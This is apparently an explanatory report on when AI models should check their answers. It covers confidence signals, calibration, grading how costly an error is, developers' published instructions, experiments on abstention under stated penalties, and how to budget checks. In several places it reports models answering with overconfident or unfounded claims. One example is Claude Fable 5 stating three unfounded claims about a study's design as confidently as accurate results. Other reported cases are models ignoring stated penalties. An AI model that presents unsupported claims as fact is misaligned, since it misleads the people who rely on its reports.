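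The study included no leading commercial models, and the reasoning models ran at their lowest setting. Sadi and colleagues also had to relabel 247 replies because they had scored requests for clarification as answers, mostly as wrong ones. These limits make the result more useful as a warning about default wording than as a precise estimate for current assistants.

Counting hedges in a model's full output can predict errors largely because the count reflects the output's length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the output of Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. The count had an AUROC of 0.81, which fell to 0.47, about chance, after a correction for length. Long outputs contain more hedges, and hard problems tend to produce long outputs. Length alone scored between 0.76 and 0.97 on open-ended mathematics,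 but it lost more of its accuracy on new kinds of questions than most other signals did.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer. For free text, the company also needs a way to group answers that mean the same thing. With eight samples per problem from two Qwen3 models, Althoubi found AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.81 to 0.89 on four other benchmarks.

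Those are among the best results for any signal, but agreement is expensive to measure. Seven extra samples cost about 5.6 cents at the mid-range prices, nearly twice the cost of the example's three-cent check. Spending that much to decide whether to run a search makes no sense, though it could be worthwhile before a $5 human review.

An alternative that takes less compute is to use the probability the model assigned to the first token of its answer, if the provider reveals it. On factual questions, *The First Token Knows* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.82 for this probability, 0.79 for agreement in meaning and 0.70 for stated confidence. The three models tested were small, and token probabilities may not work as well after long reasoning. In Althoubi's tests of Qwen3-8B, a higher answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong answer with reasoning on.

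Agreement among a model's repeated answers is not a reliable sign of correctness when the model keeps making the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. At least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. In a smaller test of Claude models, the corresponding error rates were 20% for Sonnet 4.6, 36% for Opus 4.7 and 43% for Haiku 4.5. Some of the agreement may have come from a preference for certain answer positions. When Ding shuffled the options in a small sample, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%.

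When a model gets a problem wrong, reasoning makes it more likely to give the same wrong answer on another try. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and in all ten comparisons two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one mathematics benchmark, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also reduced the number of errors, so it was still worth using, but the remaining errors were harder to detect by resampling.

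### Internal activations

As a model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A company that runs the model itself can record the activations for questions with known answers and train a small classifier on them to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The classifier takes very little compute to run, but companies that rent a model through a provider usually can't see its activations.

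A model's activations can help predict whether its answer is correct even when its stated confidence doesn't. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B gave its maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. Classifiers trained on its activations scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer.

Some classifiers predict errors before the model has written anything. The one in *No Answer Needed* (2025), trained on trivia questions, outperformed the baselines on every other dataset except one of school mathematics. Reasoning makes early prediction harder, perhaps because the answer depends heavily on steps the model hasn't taken yet. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.64 for a simple classifier on GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, and 0.76 for a more complex one.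 Similar classifiers can also predict when a model needs a tool.

A classifier may have learned something simpler than whether the model knows the answer. Ghosh and colleagues trained one on a model's activations to predict whether repeated samples would disagree. On factual questions, the best layers averaged an AUROC of 0.88. But a program that used only the words of the question did at least as well in nine of 11 tests as the classifier did at the earliest layer where it worked. A company should try the word-based program first, since it doesn't need the activations.

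A classifier can also be very good at detecting intermediate errors but poor at predicting wrong final answers. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic. Their classifiers detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 but were close to chance at predicting whether it would make the final answer wrong. Only the final answer matters for a checking policy, so a company has to test the classifier on that.

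### The type of question

A company can also sort questions by type and use each type's measured error rate as the estimate. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the models got 57.4% of specialist questions and 34.0% of general ones wrong, and the gap was at least 21 points for every model. Those rates give question type alone an AUROC of about 0.62, so it predicted errors better than hedging did on the same answers, without using the text of the answer.

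The number of steps a question takes also helps estimate the chance of error. Given only the relevant documents, all six of Sánchez's models correctly answered every question that took two linked look-ups. On questions that took five, they got between 55% and 86% right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, that range fell to 38–71%.

Estimating error by question type gives every question of the same type the same estimate, so it can't identify which answers are wrong. The categories may also reflect how the questions were collected. Many of the specialist questions in *Wrong with Confidence* came from a benchmark designed to trick models, which probably widened the gap. Error rates measured on one model may also not hold for its successor.

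### Claims that outrun the visible evidence

The remaining signal is a mismatch between what an answer claims and what the model has seen. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) designed an artificial task in which a program can detect this mismatch exactly. The model sees a table of five candidates and must name the only one that qualifies, or answer that the table doesn't establish one. The table lists one important field as not supplied. The instructions say that this means unknown rather than false, and they forbid guessing. The model may look up the field with a single tool call.

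The program tries every possible value of the missing field. If the correct answer depends on the value, and the model has named a candidate without looking up the field, the claim is unsupported. The program doesn't need to know the right answer, so it also catches lucky guesses.

Qwen3-32B made unsupported claims in 33 of 512 responses. In one of them, it wrote in its reasoning that the missing field could matter, but then treated the field as a "no". Gemma 4 31B looked up the field all 512 times, so it made no unsupported claims.

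Bronder then returned to the exact point at which Qwen had made each of the 33 claims and continued the conversation in three ways. The tool replies had the same format and length and differed in a single character:

| Reply from the tool | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the claim | Withdrew it in 33 of 33 cases |
| Evidence for the claim | Kept it in 33 of 33 cases |
| No value for the field | Kept it in 33 of 33 cases |

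The empty reply amounted to a reconsideration, but it corrected none of the claims because the model still lacked a fact it couldn't work out.

In a separate experiment, Bronder turned the detector into an automatic checking rule. Qwen made an unsupported claim in 21 of 64 cases with a missing field. Of those claims, 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. The rule triggered one tool call for each of these claims. The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones, which raised the total correct from 54 to 64.

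Bronder tested only two models, each in one configuration, on two closely related artificial tasks. The failure was also erratic, as 29 of the 31 prompts that produced it did so in only one of two attempts. Every correction withdrew a claim, so the experiments don't show whether evidence would also move the model from "not established" to a positive answer. In 32 further cases, the table was already complete and no correct answer changed. But Bronder deliberately sent redundant evidence in 30 of them, so these cases don't show how often the rule would run needless checks.

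The rule is hard to use in practice mainly because it needs a list of what is missing and what values it could take, and ordinary questions don't come with one. A company could approximate the rule by flagging names, dates and figures that appear neither in the user's message nor in any source the assistant opened. This approach would also flag a lot of correct general knowledge, and it would need testing.

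Still, this kind of comparison can catch errors that tone doesn't reveal. While helping Sánchez with his paper, Claude Fable 5 presented accurate tables of results and three unfounded claims about the study's design in the same confident tone. Sánchez noticed that its account of the design was inconsistent, challenged it and then checked the documents.

### Turning a signal into a probability

The checking rule needs a probability, and most of these signals provide only a score. To convert one into the other, the company takes a random sample of answers, has someone establish which are wrong, groups them by score and calculates the error rate in each group. Suppose it does this for 1,000 working answers in the running example, with these invented results:

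| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong | Measured error rate | Above the 2.0% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97–100 | 800 | 12 | 1.5% | No |
| 85–96 | 150 | 24 | 16% | Yes |
| Under 85 | 50 | 24 | 48% | Yes |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | Yes |

The company should now check only the 200 answers in the lower two groups. For every 1,000 working answers, the net gain is about $178, compared with $163 for checking them all. The improvement is modest because the checks are cheap. If waiting added 17 cents to the cost of each check, checking everything would lose about $7, while checking only the 200 would still gain $144.

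The sample has to be large enough to support the decision. With 12 errors in 800 answers, the true rate in the top group could plausibly be from 0.8% to 2.6%, so the company can't be sure that skipping those checks is right. It should label more answers from that group before relying on the result.

An overconfident signal leads the company to skip checks it needs. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence of 98.5% in Sánchez's test implies a 1.5% chance of error, which is below the threshold for working answers, but the measured error rate was 17.1%. At that rate, each skipped check on a working answer would cost the company about 61 cents in expected savings. An underconfident signal leads the company to pay for needless checks.

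Recalibration can correct the average without making the signal better at finding errors. If the company replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's 98.5% with 82.9%, it would rightly start checking, but it still couldn't tell which 21 of the 123 answers were wrong. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that uses one fitted number to make a model's probabilities less extreme. The method removed most of the calibration error, but the AUROC for one model, Jais, was only 0.58 to 0.60.

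The company also has to repeat this process when it changes models. When Althoubi fitted a combined score on Gemma 3 models and applied it to Olmo 3 models, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 34 percentage points, compared with 10 for a score fitted on Olmo 3. The ranking of answers transferred much better than the probabilities did.

### Errors that every filter passes

Even a good filter lets some errors through. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a trained score with an AUROC of 0.88, on answers of which 81% were right. Of every 1,000 answers, the score would accept about 650, including about 32 of the 190 errors, and hold back the other 350 for checking. Those 32 are the errors that look most like right answers, and the score doesn't distinguish them from the right answers it accepts.

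Resampling is least useful when a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error. According to Althoubi's summary of the paper, a measure of disagreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.88 for other errors but only 0.46 for self-consistent ones. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), agreement among samples was close to chance (0.52 to 0.54) at detecting errors in answers to which two small models had given a probability of at least 95%.

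Althoubi combined six signals, but the result was no better than agreement alone on benchmarks that the combination hadn't been fitted to. A second model may not help either. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of 14 questions that both got wrong.

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) covers six models that attach a probability to the option they choose. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, the error rate ranged from 1.7% for the best model to 10.8% for the worst. In the running example, consequential answers are worth checking when the chance of error is above 1.2%, so even the best model's most confident answers would be worth checking. A company should use confidence signals mainly to choose which working answers to check, and should check consequential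 answers however confident the model seems. If it skips checks on confident answers, it needs random audits to find the errors among them.

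## Judging how much an error would cost

A company that checks every consequential answer, however confident the model seems, must first work out which answers are consequential. It may not be able to tell from the question alone, because the loss from an error depends on what people do with the answer.

### What makes an error costly

An error does more harm when nobody can undo its consequences. A traveler who books a ticket for the wrong day loses a few minutes if the ticket is refundable and the fare if it isn't. Someone who misses the deadline to appeal a court ruling usually loses the right to appeal.

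An error does less harm when someone will catch it in time. A misspelled function name stops a program within seconds, but an invented statistic in a report may go unnoticed until a reader looks it up. The company behind the assistant shouldn't count on users to catch errors, since they don't object to most of them.

The loss from an error grows in proportion to the number of people who rely on the answer. A mistake that costs each reader ten cents costs $500 in total in a leaflet for 5,000 readers, as much as one consequential error in the running example.

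An error may also harm someone other than the user. If a landlord asks how much notice to give a tenant, the tenant bears much of the loss from a wrong answer. The tenant never agreed to that risk and isn't in the conversation to object. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, gives the similar example of false and damaging information about a person, which social media may then amplify. Such an error is also hard to take back.

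A rough estimate of the stakes can combine these points:

*L* = *n* × [*sF* + (1 − *s*)*D*].

Here *n* is the number of people affected, *s* the chance that someone catches the error in time, *F* the cost of fixing it then, and *D* the damage if nobody does. *D* includes harm to people other than the user.

Suppose a US taxpayer owes $4,000 and files three weeks late because an assistant gave the wrong deadline. The late-filing penalty is generally 5% of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month, so here it is $200. If the taxpayer has an even chance of learning the right date from a reminder in time, and correcting the calendar costs a dollar, the expected cost of the error is about $100. The same error usually costs nothing for someone who is due a refund.

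### A grading with three levels

The company doesn't need an exact figure for each answer. It only needs to know which side of a few boundaries the answer falls on, and the threshold formula gives those boundaries. At the running example's error rate for casual answers, the three-cent check pays for itself once the stakes exceed $1.34. Suppose that a person's $5 review would repair 90% of errors and spoil nothing. At the error rate for consequential answers, that review becomes a better choice than the three-cent check at about $290. Rounded, the boundaries give three grades:

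| Grade | Loss if the answer is wrong | Typical case | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | Under $1 | The user can shrug it off | A film's release year, to settle an argument | No check |
| Working | $1 to $300 | Costs time or money, but someone can repair the damage | A tax deadline | Automatic check |
| Consequential | Over $300 | Hard to undo, slow to surface or shared by many | A child's drug dose | Automatic check, plus a person or a second source where possible |

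These boundaries leave out users' waiting time. Adding 17 cents per check for that time would raise the lower boundary to about $9 for casual answers and $5 for working ones.

The drug dose belongs in the top grade even if someone will probably catch the mistake. Suppose a parent or pharmacist notices a tenfold overdose nine times out of ten, and the tenth case does $20,000 of harm. The stakes are still about $2,000. A company that doesn't want to put a price on an injury can assign all doses to the top grade and skip the calculation.

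### Casual questions with high stakes

A wrong answer about the film's release year can also have legal consequences. In the United States, films published in 1930 entered the public domain in January 2026, while those from 1931 that are still under copyright stay protected until 2027. A producer who asks for the year to decide whether to use footage without a license could face a legal claim if the answer is one year off. The producer may word the question exactly as someone settling an argument would.

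The stakes of other questions are hidden because the user doesn't know about the danger. Grapefruit juice can raise the level of some cholesterol drugs in the blood, but a person who asks whether it makes a healthy breakfast may not think to mention a prescription. The company can handle this by averaging over the people who might be asking. If one in 100 of them takes an affected drug and would lose $500 from false reassurance, the average stakes are about $5 even if the answer hardly matters to the other 99, and that is enough to move the question from casual to working.

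Earlier messages often show how much is at stake, so the company should rate the stakes of the whole conversation, not only the latest question. Signs of higher stakes include a medicine, a sum of money, a legal deadline, a wider audience ("for our website") or an action the user is about to take. If a question has two readings with very different stakes, the assistant can ask what the answer is for. Answering takes the user a few seconds, which is reasonable before a licensing decision but too much to ask with every film question.

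### Do stakes change what one knows?

Keith DeRose's *Contextualism and Knowledge Attributions* (1992) describes a similar case, which philosophers have long argued about. A man wants to deposit his pay on a Friday, but the line at the bank is long. He remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier, so he says he knows it will be open tomorrow. In a second version, an important payment will bounce if the money isn't in the account by Monday, and his wife points out that banks change their hours. He has the same evidence as before, but now he says he doesn't know and goes in to make sure.

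DeRose held that the man speaks truly both times, because the standard for the word "know" is higher in the second conversation. Jason Stanley, in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), argued that knowledge itself depends on what is at stake for the person. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath took a similar view in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002), reasoning that anyone who knows something can rationally act on it, so a person who ought to check first doesn't yet know.

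Another view is that the man knows the bank's hours all along and the stakes only give him a reason to check. This view requires that it can make sense to double-check something you know. Jane Friedman's claim in *Inquiry and Belief* (2019) that one shouldn't inquire into a question while believing an answer to it conflicts with this. Elise Woodard replies in *Why Double-Check?* (2022) that people can know something and still gain from checking it, for example by becoming certain or by making the belief more resistant to later doubts.

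All of them can agree that the man should go into the bank, so a checking policy doesn't need to settle the dispute. But it must keep the estimate of how likely an error is separate from the estimate of how much harm it would do. An assistant that is 98% sure of a dose should still report 98% when a child's health depends on it. The stakes already affect whether it should run a check, so lowering its confidence as well would count them twice.

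### What developers tell their models

The main AI developers publish instructions that mention many of these considerations, but they seldom connect them to a rule for checking.

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gives wrong medication dosages as an example of an "execution error", a mistake in a task that the assistant has understood. The suggested remedies include avoiding factual and reasoning errors, expressing uncertainty and having the assistant control the side effects of its actions. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI also told the assistant to use more reasoning or tool calls to improve an uncertain answer, and to make its doubts more prominent when an error would do more harm.

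According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for agents in September 2025. Agents should minimize irreversible actions, disclose them and prefer reversible approaches. The August 18, 2026 update clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The changes listed for that update don't include a rule for grading stakes.

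OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5, from August 2025, recommends setting a separate threshold for each tool for how uncertain the model must be before it asks the user. A shopping agent should ask at a slight doubt before paying, but hardly ever before searching. The guide for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, includes a sample instruction that tells the model to reread legal, financial and safety-sensitive answers for unstated assumptions, unsupported numbers and overly strong wording. The instruction covers the right subjects, but rereading an answer can't supply a missing fact.

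Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists factors for weighing a possible harm, including its probability, its severity, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and whether they consented. These are close to the factors in the grading above, but the constitution offers them mainly for deciding whether to help with a risky request, not for choosing which answers Claude should verify. For agents, it advises particular care before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile.

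Anthropic also publishes the system prompts, or standing instructions, of its consumer apps. In the May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4, it told the model to think carefully before accepting a user's correction, since users sometimes make mistakes. The instruction applies whenever a user objects, whether the question is about a film or a drug dose.

Models also don't always follow published instructions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Spec its formal framework for model behavior but also describes it as partly a target. When OpenAI tested its models against the Spec, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover every kind of rule, so compliance on high-stakes answers could be higher or lower.

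Users make some of these judgments themselves. ChatGPT lets them choose how long a model thinks, and in January 2026 OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light settings after observing that people preferred faster replies. OpenAI had earlier recommended its o3-pro model for questions "where reliability matters more than speed". Leaving the choice to users works when they recognize a high-stakes question, but it doesn't protect someone who asks about grapefruit juice without realizing that a wrong answer could be harmful.

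At least one system has responded to signs of high stakes automatically, without waiting for a complaint. In 2025, OpenAI used a router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models. In October, it switched to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which it said handled them just as well. The router chose which model would answer, but didn't necessarily start a check.

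### Telling a model the price of a mistake

The simplest way to make an assistant weigh stakes would be to tell it how bad an error would be and let it decide. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with a method called RiskEval. They told a model that a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points and "ABSTAIN" scored zero. They also asked it to state its confidence as a number.

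If a model is right with probability *c* and the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, its expected score from answering is *c* − (1 − *c*)λ. That is above zero only when *c* exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above 50% when the penalty is 1, about 91% when it is 10, and about 99% when it is 100.

The researchers varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 for ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, but the rate of abstention hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models kept answering almost every question, even when their own stated confidence was low enough that they should have abstained. Telling them to use that confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

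The models' stated confidence also stayed flat. Wang and colleagues consider this a good sign, because a penalty doesn't make an answer any less likely to be true. The models correctly kept their confidence separate from the penalty, but they failed to combine the two when making a decision.

The researchers then applied the threshold themselves. They took each model's stated confidence and replaced its answer with an abstention if the figure was too low for the penalty. These are the results for three of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 and above:

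| Model | Score with its own decisions | Score with the threshold imposed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | 0.685 |

Each score is the average points per question, divided by 1 + λ. At high penalties, the score is close to the negative of the share of questions the model got wrong, so Gemini 3 Flash answered roughly half the questions wrong on its own and about a sixth wrong with the threshold. The ten models' gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.69.

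None of the ten models reached zero, the score for abstaining every time. Many wrong answers passed the threshold because the models were overconfident. Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% confidence on average, and its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points. Applying the threshold outside the model accounts for the stakes correctly, but it still requires a calibrated probability.

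The gains were much smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that most of the models answered far better. The threshold added an average of between 0.02 and 0.16 across all penalties. A threshold may therefore bring only a modest improvement for an assistant that is right most of the time.

### High abstention without attention to stakes

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that a model that often declines to answer may be responding only to the wording of the prompt, rather than taking the stakes into account. The main tests prompted 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold.

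At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

In another test, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention on real questions rose by only about three points when the threshold went from 50% to 90%.

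Moon also tried an outside threshold, using a probability recalibrated on answers with known grades. At a threshold of 50%, the models answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, while with the "I abstain" line they answered only 7%, with 82% accuracy. The outside threshold scored clearly better at 50%, but there was no clear difference at 75%.

The outside threshold also depended on its calibration data. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set with many obscure subjects, it did worse at 75% than abstaining on every question. A company would have to calibrate its threshold on the kinds of questions its own users ask.

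### Evidence that models can use their confidence

Other experiments have had better results. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When the researchers added a fifth option for questions without a clearly correct answer, GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time. Its confidence before this option was added predicted these choices far better than question difficulty did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

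To show that confidence caused Gemma 3 27B's choices to answer or abstain, researchers altered the model's internal activations. The abstention rate rose to 66.5% when they pushed the model toward low confidence and fell to 7.0% when they pushed it toward high confidence.

The researchers then told the models to answer only when their confidence was above a stated threshold. The models abstained more often as this threshold rose, but they followed the instruction loosely. At a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when it was 80% confident, though it should have answered every time. Gemma barely responded to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that worked.

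Prompt design may explain part of the contrast with RiskEval. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt gave the model the threshold and had it choose an answer, rate it, and then compare the rating with the threshold. RiskEval left models to derive the threshold from a penalty. But the smaller models in Moon's tests did poorly even with a direct threshold, so the form of the instruction can't be the whole explanation.

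Kalai and colleagues devised the scoring rule in Moon's prompts. Moon reports that in their experiment, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

### Training for a set penalty

A developer can also build the penalty for wrong answers into training. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first found that 11 frontier models rarely abstained, even when a wrong answer carried a 100-point penalty. They then trained small models with a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer.

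Raising the training penalty from 0 to 10 cut Qwen3.5-4B's wrong answers on competition mathematics from 11.4% to 2.75% of all questions. At the higher penalty, the model declined 34% of the questions, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 88.6% to 95.8%. Too high a penalty can make a model useless. In a separate test on logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 declined every puzzle.

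Each of these models learned a single level of caution. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on varying penalties and stated the current penalty in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A company could use a cautious model for high-stakes questions and an ordinary one for the rest, but it would need something other than those models to sort the questions.

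Mohamadi and colleagues also used abstention to decide when to call another model. They gave each problem to the most cautious model first, and whenever a model answered "I don't know", they passed the problem to a less cautious one. On the mathematics problems, this method got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 model calls per problem. A majority vote among 16 samples from the ordinary model got 91.05%.

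### From abstaining to checking

Most of these experiments are about abstaining, which differs from checking. An assistant that abstains gives up the chance to help, while one that checks usually still answers, a little later. A model that won't abstain might therefore still search. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) directly tested the choice to check.

The first task is a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can pick a box at once or open boxes first, but each box it opens multiplies the prize by a discount. If the most likely box has a 60% chance of holding the prize and opening a box leaves 80% of the prize's value, the model should look first. If opening a box leaves only 50%, it should pick immediately.

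When the small model Qwen3-8B had the probabilities, it followed the best strategy in 94% of games with room to reason, but in only 20% without it. The rate was 23% when the model didn't have the probabilities, which is less surprising because it needed them.

The gains were smaller in more realistic tasks. On factual questions, the model could answer from memory or accept a penalty to retrieve a document. When the researchers gave it an estimate of its chance of being right, based on its stated confidence and corrected against known results, its average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. In a coding task, estimates of how a data file was likely to be formatted raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.240. Further training without those estimates produced a model that always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, however large the penalty for testing.

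Ding and colleagues varied the cost of a check but not the harm from an error. The threshold formula depends on the ratio of the two, so a model that can account for one should in principle be able to account for the other, but the experiment doesn't test that.

| Study | Models | Choice | What varied | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (RiskEval) | Ten, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini | Answer or abstain | Stated penalty | Almost none |
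| Moon | Open models up to 32 billion parameters | Answer or abstain | Stated threshold | Almost none |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 11 frontier models | Answer or abstain | Stated penalty | Almost none |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Small Qwen models | Answer or abstain | Penalty in training | Strong |
| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemma 3, DeepSeek, Qwen | Answer or ask another model | Stated threshold | Clear but imprecise |
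| Ding and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Answer or check | Price of a check | Strong in the game, modest elsewhere |

In the threshold test by Kumaran and colleagues, abstaining meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, which is close to requesting a check. That may have made abstaining more attractive than if it had meant giving up, though the study didn't compare the two.

None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and the newest commercial model in RiskEval, Gemini 3 Flash, dates from December 2025. Newer models may weigh penalties better. A company can test this by running the RiskEval prompt on its own model at several penalties, with "search first" as a third option.

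Until it has such a result, the safer arrangement is for the model to estimate the probability and the stakes, and for ordinary software to apply the threshold. AMV-Guard, the system for agents that act on remembered facts, does something similar and ran more checks as the stakes rose.

This arrangement relies on the model to recognize high stakes, which the experiments on penalties and thresholds didn't test because the prompt always supplied the number. A company can test this ability by having people grade the stakes in a few hundred conversations and comparing their grades with the model's. Underestimating the stakes is much more serious than overestimating them. In the running example, treating 10% of the consequential answers as casual would fail to prevent about $820 a day in losses, while treating 10% of the casual answers as working ones would waste about $19.

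## Dividing tool calls and waiting time among answers

So far, the company in the running example could run every check that was worth its cost. In practice, it may have a fixed daily budget, or its search provider may cap the number of requests, so a check spent on one answer is no longer available for another. Suppose the company can run 1,000 checks a day. It should rank answers by the net gain from checking each one and work down the list:

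| Checks, in order | Kind of answer | Net gain per check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 300 | Consequential | $27.37 | $8,211 |
| 301 to 1,000 | Working | $0.16 | $114 |
| 1,001 to 3,000 (over budget) | Working | $0.16 | $326 |
| 3,001 to 10,000 (over budget) | Casual | −$0.03 | −$194 |

The company gains $8,325 a day from the 1,000 checks, nearly all of it from the first 300. If it checked 1,000 answers picked at random, it would gain about $846.

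The last check in this budget goes to a working answer, so one more check would add 16 cents. Economists call this the *shadow price* of the budget, and the company can use it to decide whether to buy more capacity. If the company could run only 200 checks, one more would be worth $27.37, so buying more would pay off even at a steep surcharge. If it could run more than 3,000, the extra checks would go to casual answers and lose money, so it should leave them unused.

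Answers don't arrive in order of importance. If the company checks every working or consequential answer as it comes in, it will use up its 1,000 checks a third of the way through the day, on about 100 consequential answers and 900 working ones. The gain then falls to $2,884. To avoid this, the company can reserve 300 checks for consequential answers and use the other 700 on about a quarter of the working ones.

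When checks differ in price, the company should compare the savings per dollar spent. A three-cent automatic check saves about $913 per dollar on consequential answers and $6.43 on working ones. Suppose, as before, that a person's $5 review repairs 90% of errors and spoils no correct answers. Replacing the automatic check on a consequential answer with that review saves another $8.60 for another $4.97, or $1.73 per extra dollar. The reviews are therefore worth buying, but only after the automatic checks. With $100 a day, the company should run all 3,000 automatic checks for $90, then spend the remaining $10 on two reviews.

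### The price of a second

Checks draw on a shared budget, but each user waits separately. The company should therefore treat delay as part of the cost of each check. If a check takes *t* seconds and each second costs *w*, the net gain falls by *tw*. A check on a working answer gains 16.3 cents, so if it takes four seconds, it stops being worthwhile once a second of waiting costs more than about four cents. Longer checks have a lower limit:

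| Length of the check | Highest worthwhile price of waiting, working answers | Same, consequential answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds (a quick review by a small model) | 4.1 cents a second, or $147 an hour | $6.84 a second |
| 30 seconds | 0.54 cents a second, or $20 an hour | 91 cents a second |
| 80 seconds (a search that opens several pages) | 0.20 cents a second, or $7 an hour | 34 cents a second |

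If a user's time is worth $20 an hour, each second of waiting costs 0.56 cents. At that rate, the quick review is clearly worth the wait for a working answer, but the 30-second check is not quite worth it. For consequential answers, all three are worth the wait.

Delay can also drive users away. Jake Brutlag of Google reported in *Speed Matters* (2009) that when the company slowed its search results by 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, people made 0.2% to 0.6% fewer searches a day. But people may be more patient when they can see what they are waiting for. In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Ryan Buell and Michael Norton found that people could prefer a website that made them wait while it displayed its work to one that gave the same results instantly. A message such as "Checking the museum's website" may therefore make a delay easier to accept, even if the check is useless.

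Both findings predate AI assistants, so a company should measure the effect on its own users by delaying a random sample of answers and counting how many people leave. If a four-second delay makes one more user in 100 leave, and each lost conversation costs the company $10, each second of delay costs 2.5 cents in lost conversations. Adding the user's time brings the total to about three cents a second, not far below the four-cent limit.

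The company should run several checks at once when delay is the main concern, because the user then waits only for the slowest. If money is the main concern, it should run the checks one at a time, starting with the cheapest, and stop as soon as one settles the question.

### Need, utility and affordability

An assistant that decides when to search is already dividing tool calls among answers. Wu and colleagues tested how well models make this decision and separated it into three parts. A model *needs* a tool if its answer without it would fall below an acceptable standard. The tool's *utility* is the score with it minus the score without it, which can be negative. A call is *affordable* if the gain justifies its cost, so if only *K* calls are allowed, it is best to use them on the questions with the largest positive gains. In a checking policy, need roughly corresponds to the error probability,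 and utility depends on the repair and spoil rates.

They asked seven models for a paragraph on each of 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model looked up the claims in each paragraph, and the score was the share that were correct. Each model answered without search, with a compulsory search, and with the choice left to it. A fourth score, "best in hindsight", takes the better of the first two results for every question:

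| Model | No search | Always search | Model's choice (share searched) | Best in hindsight (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
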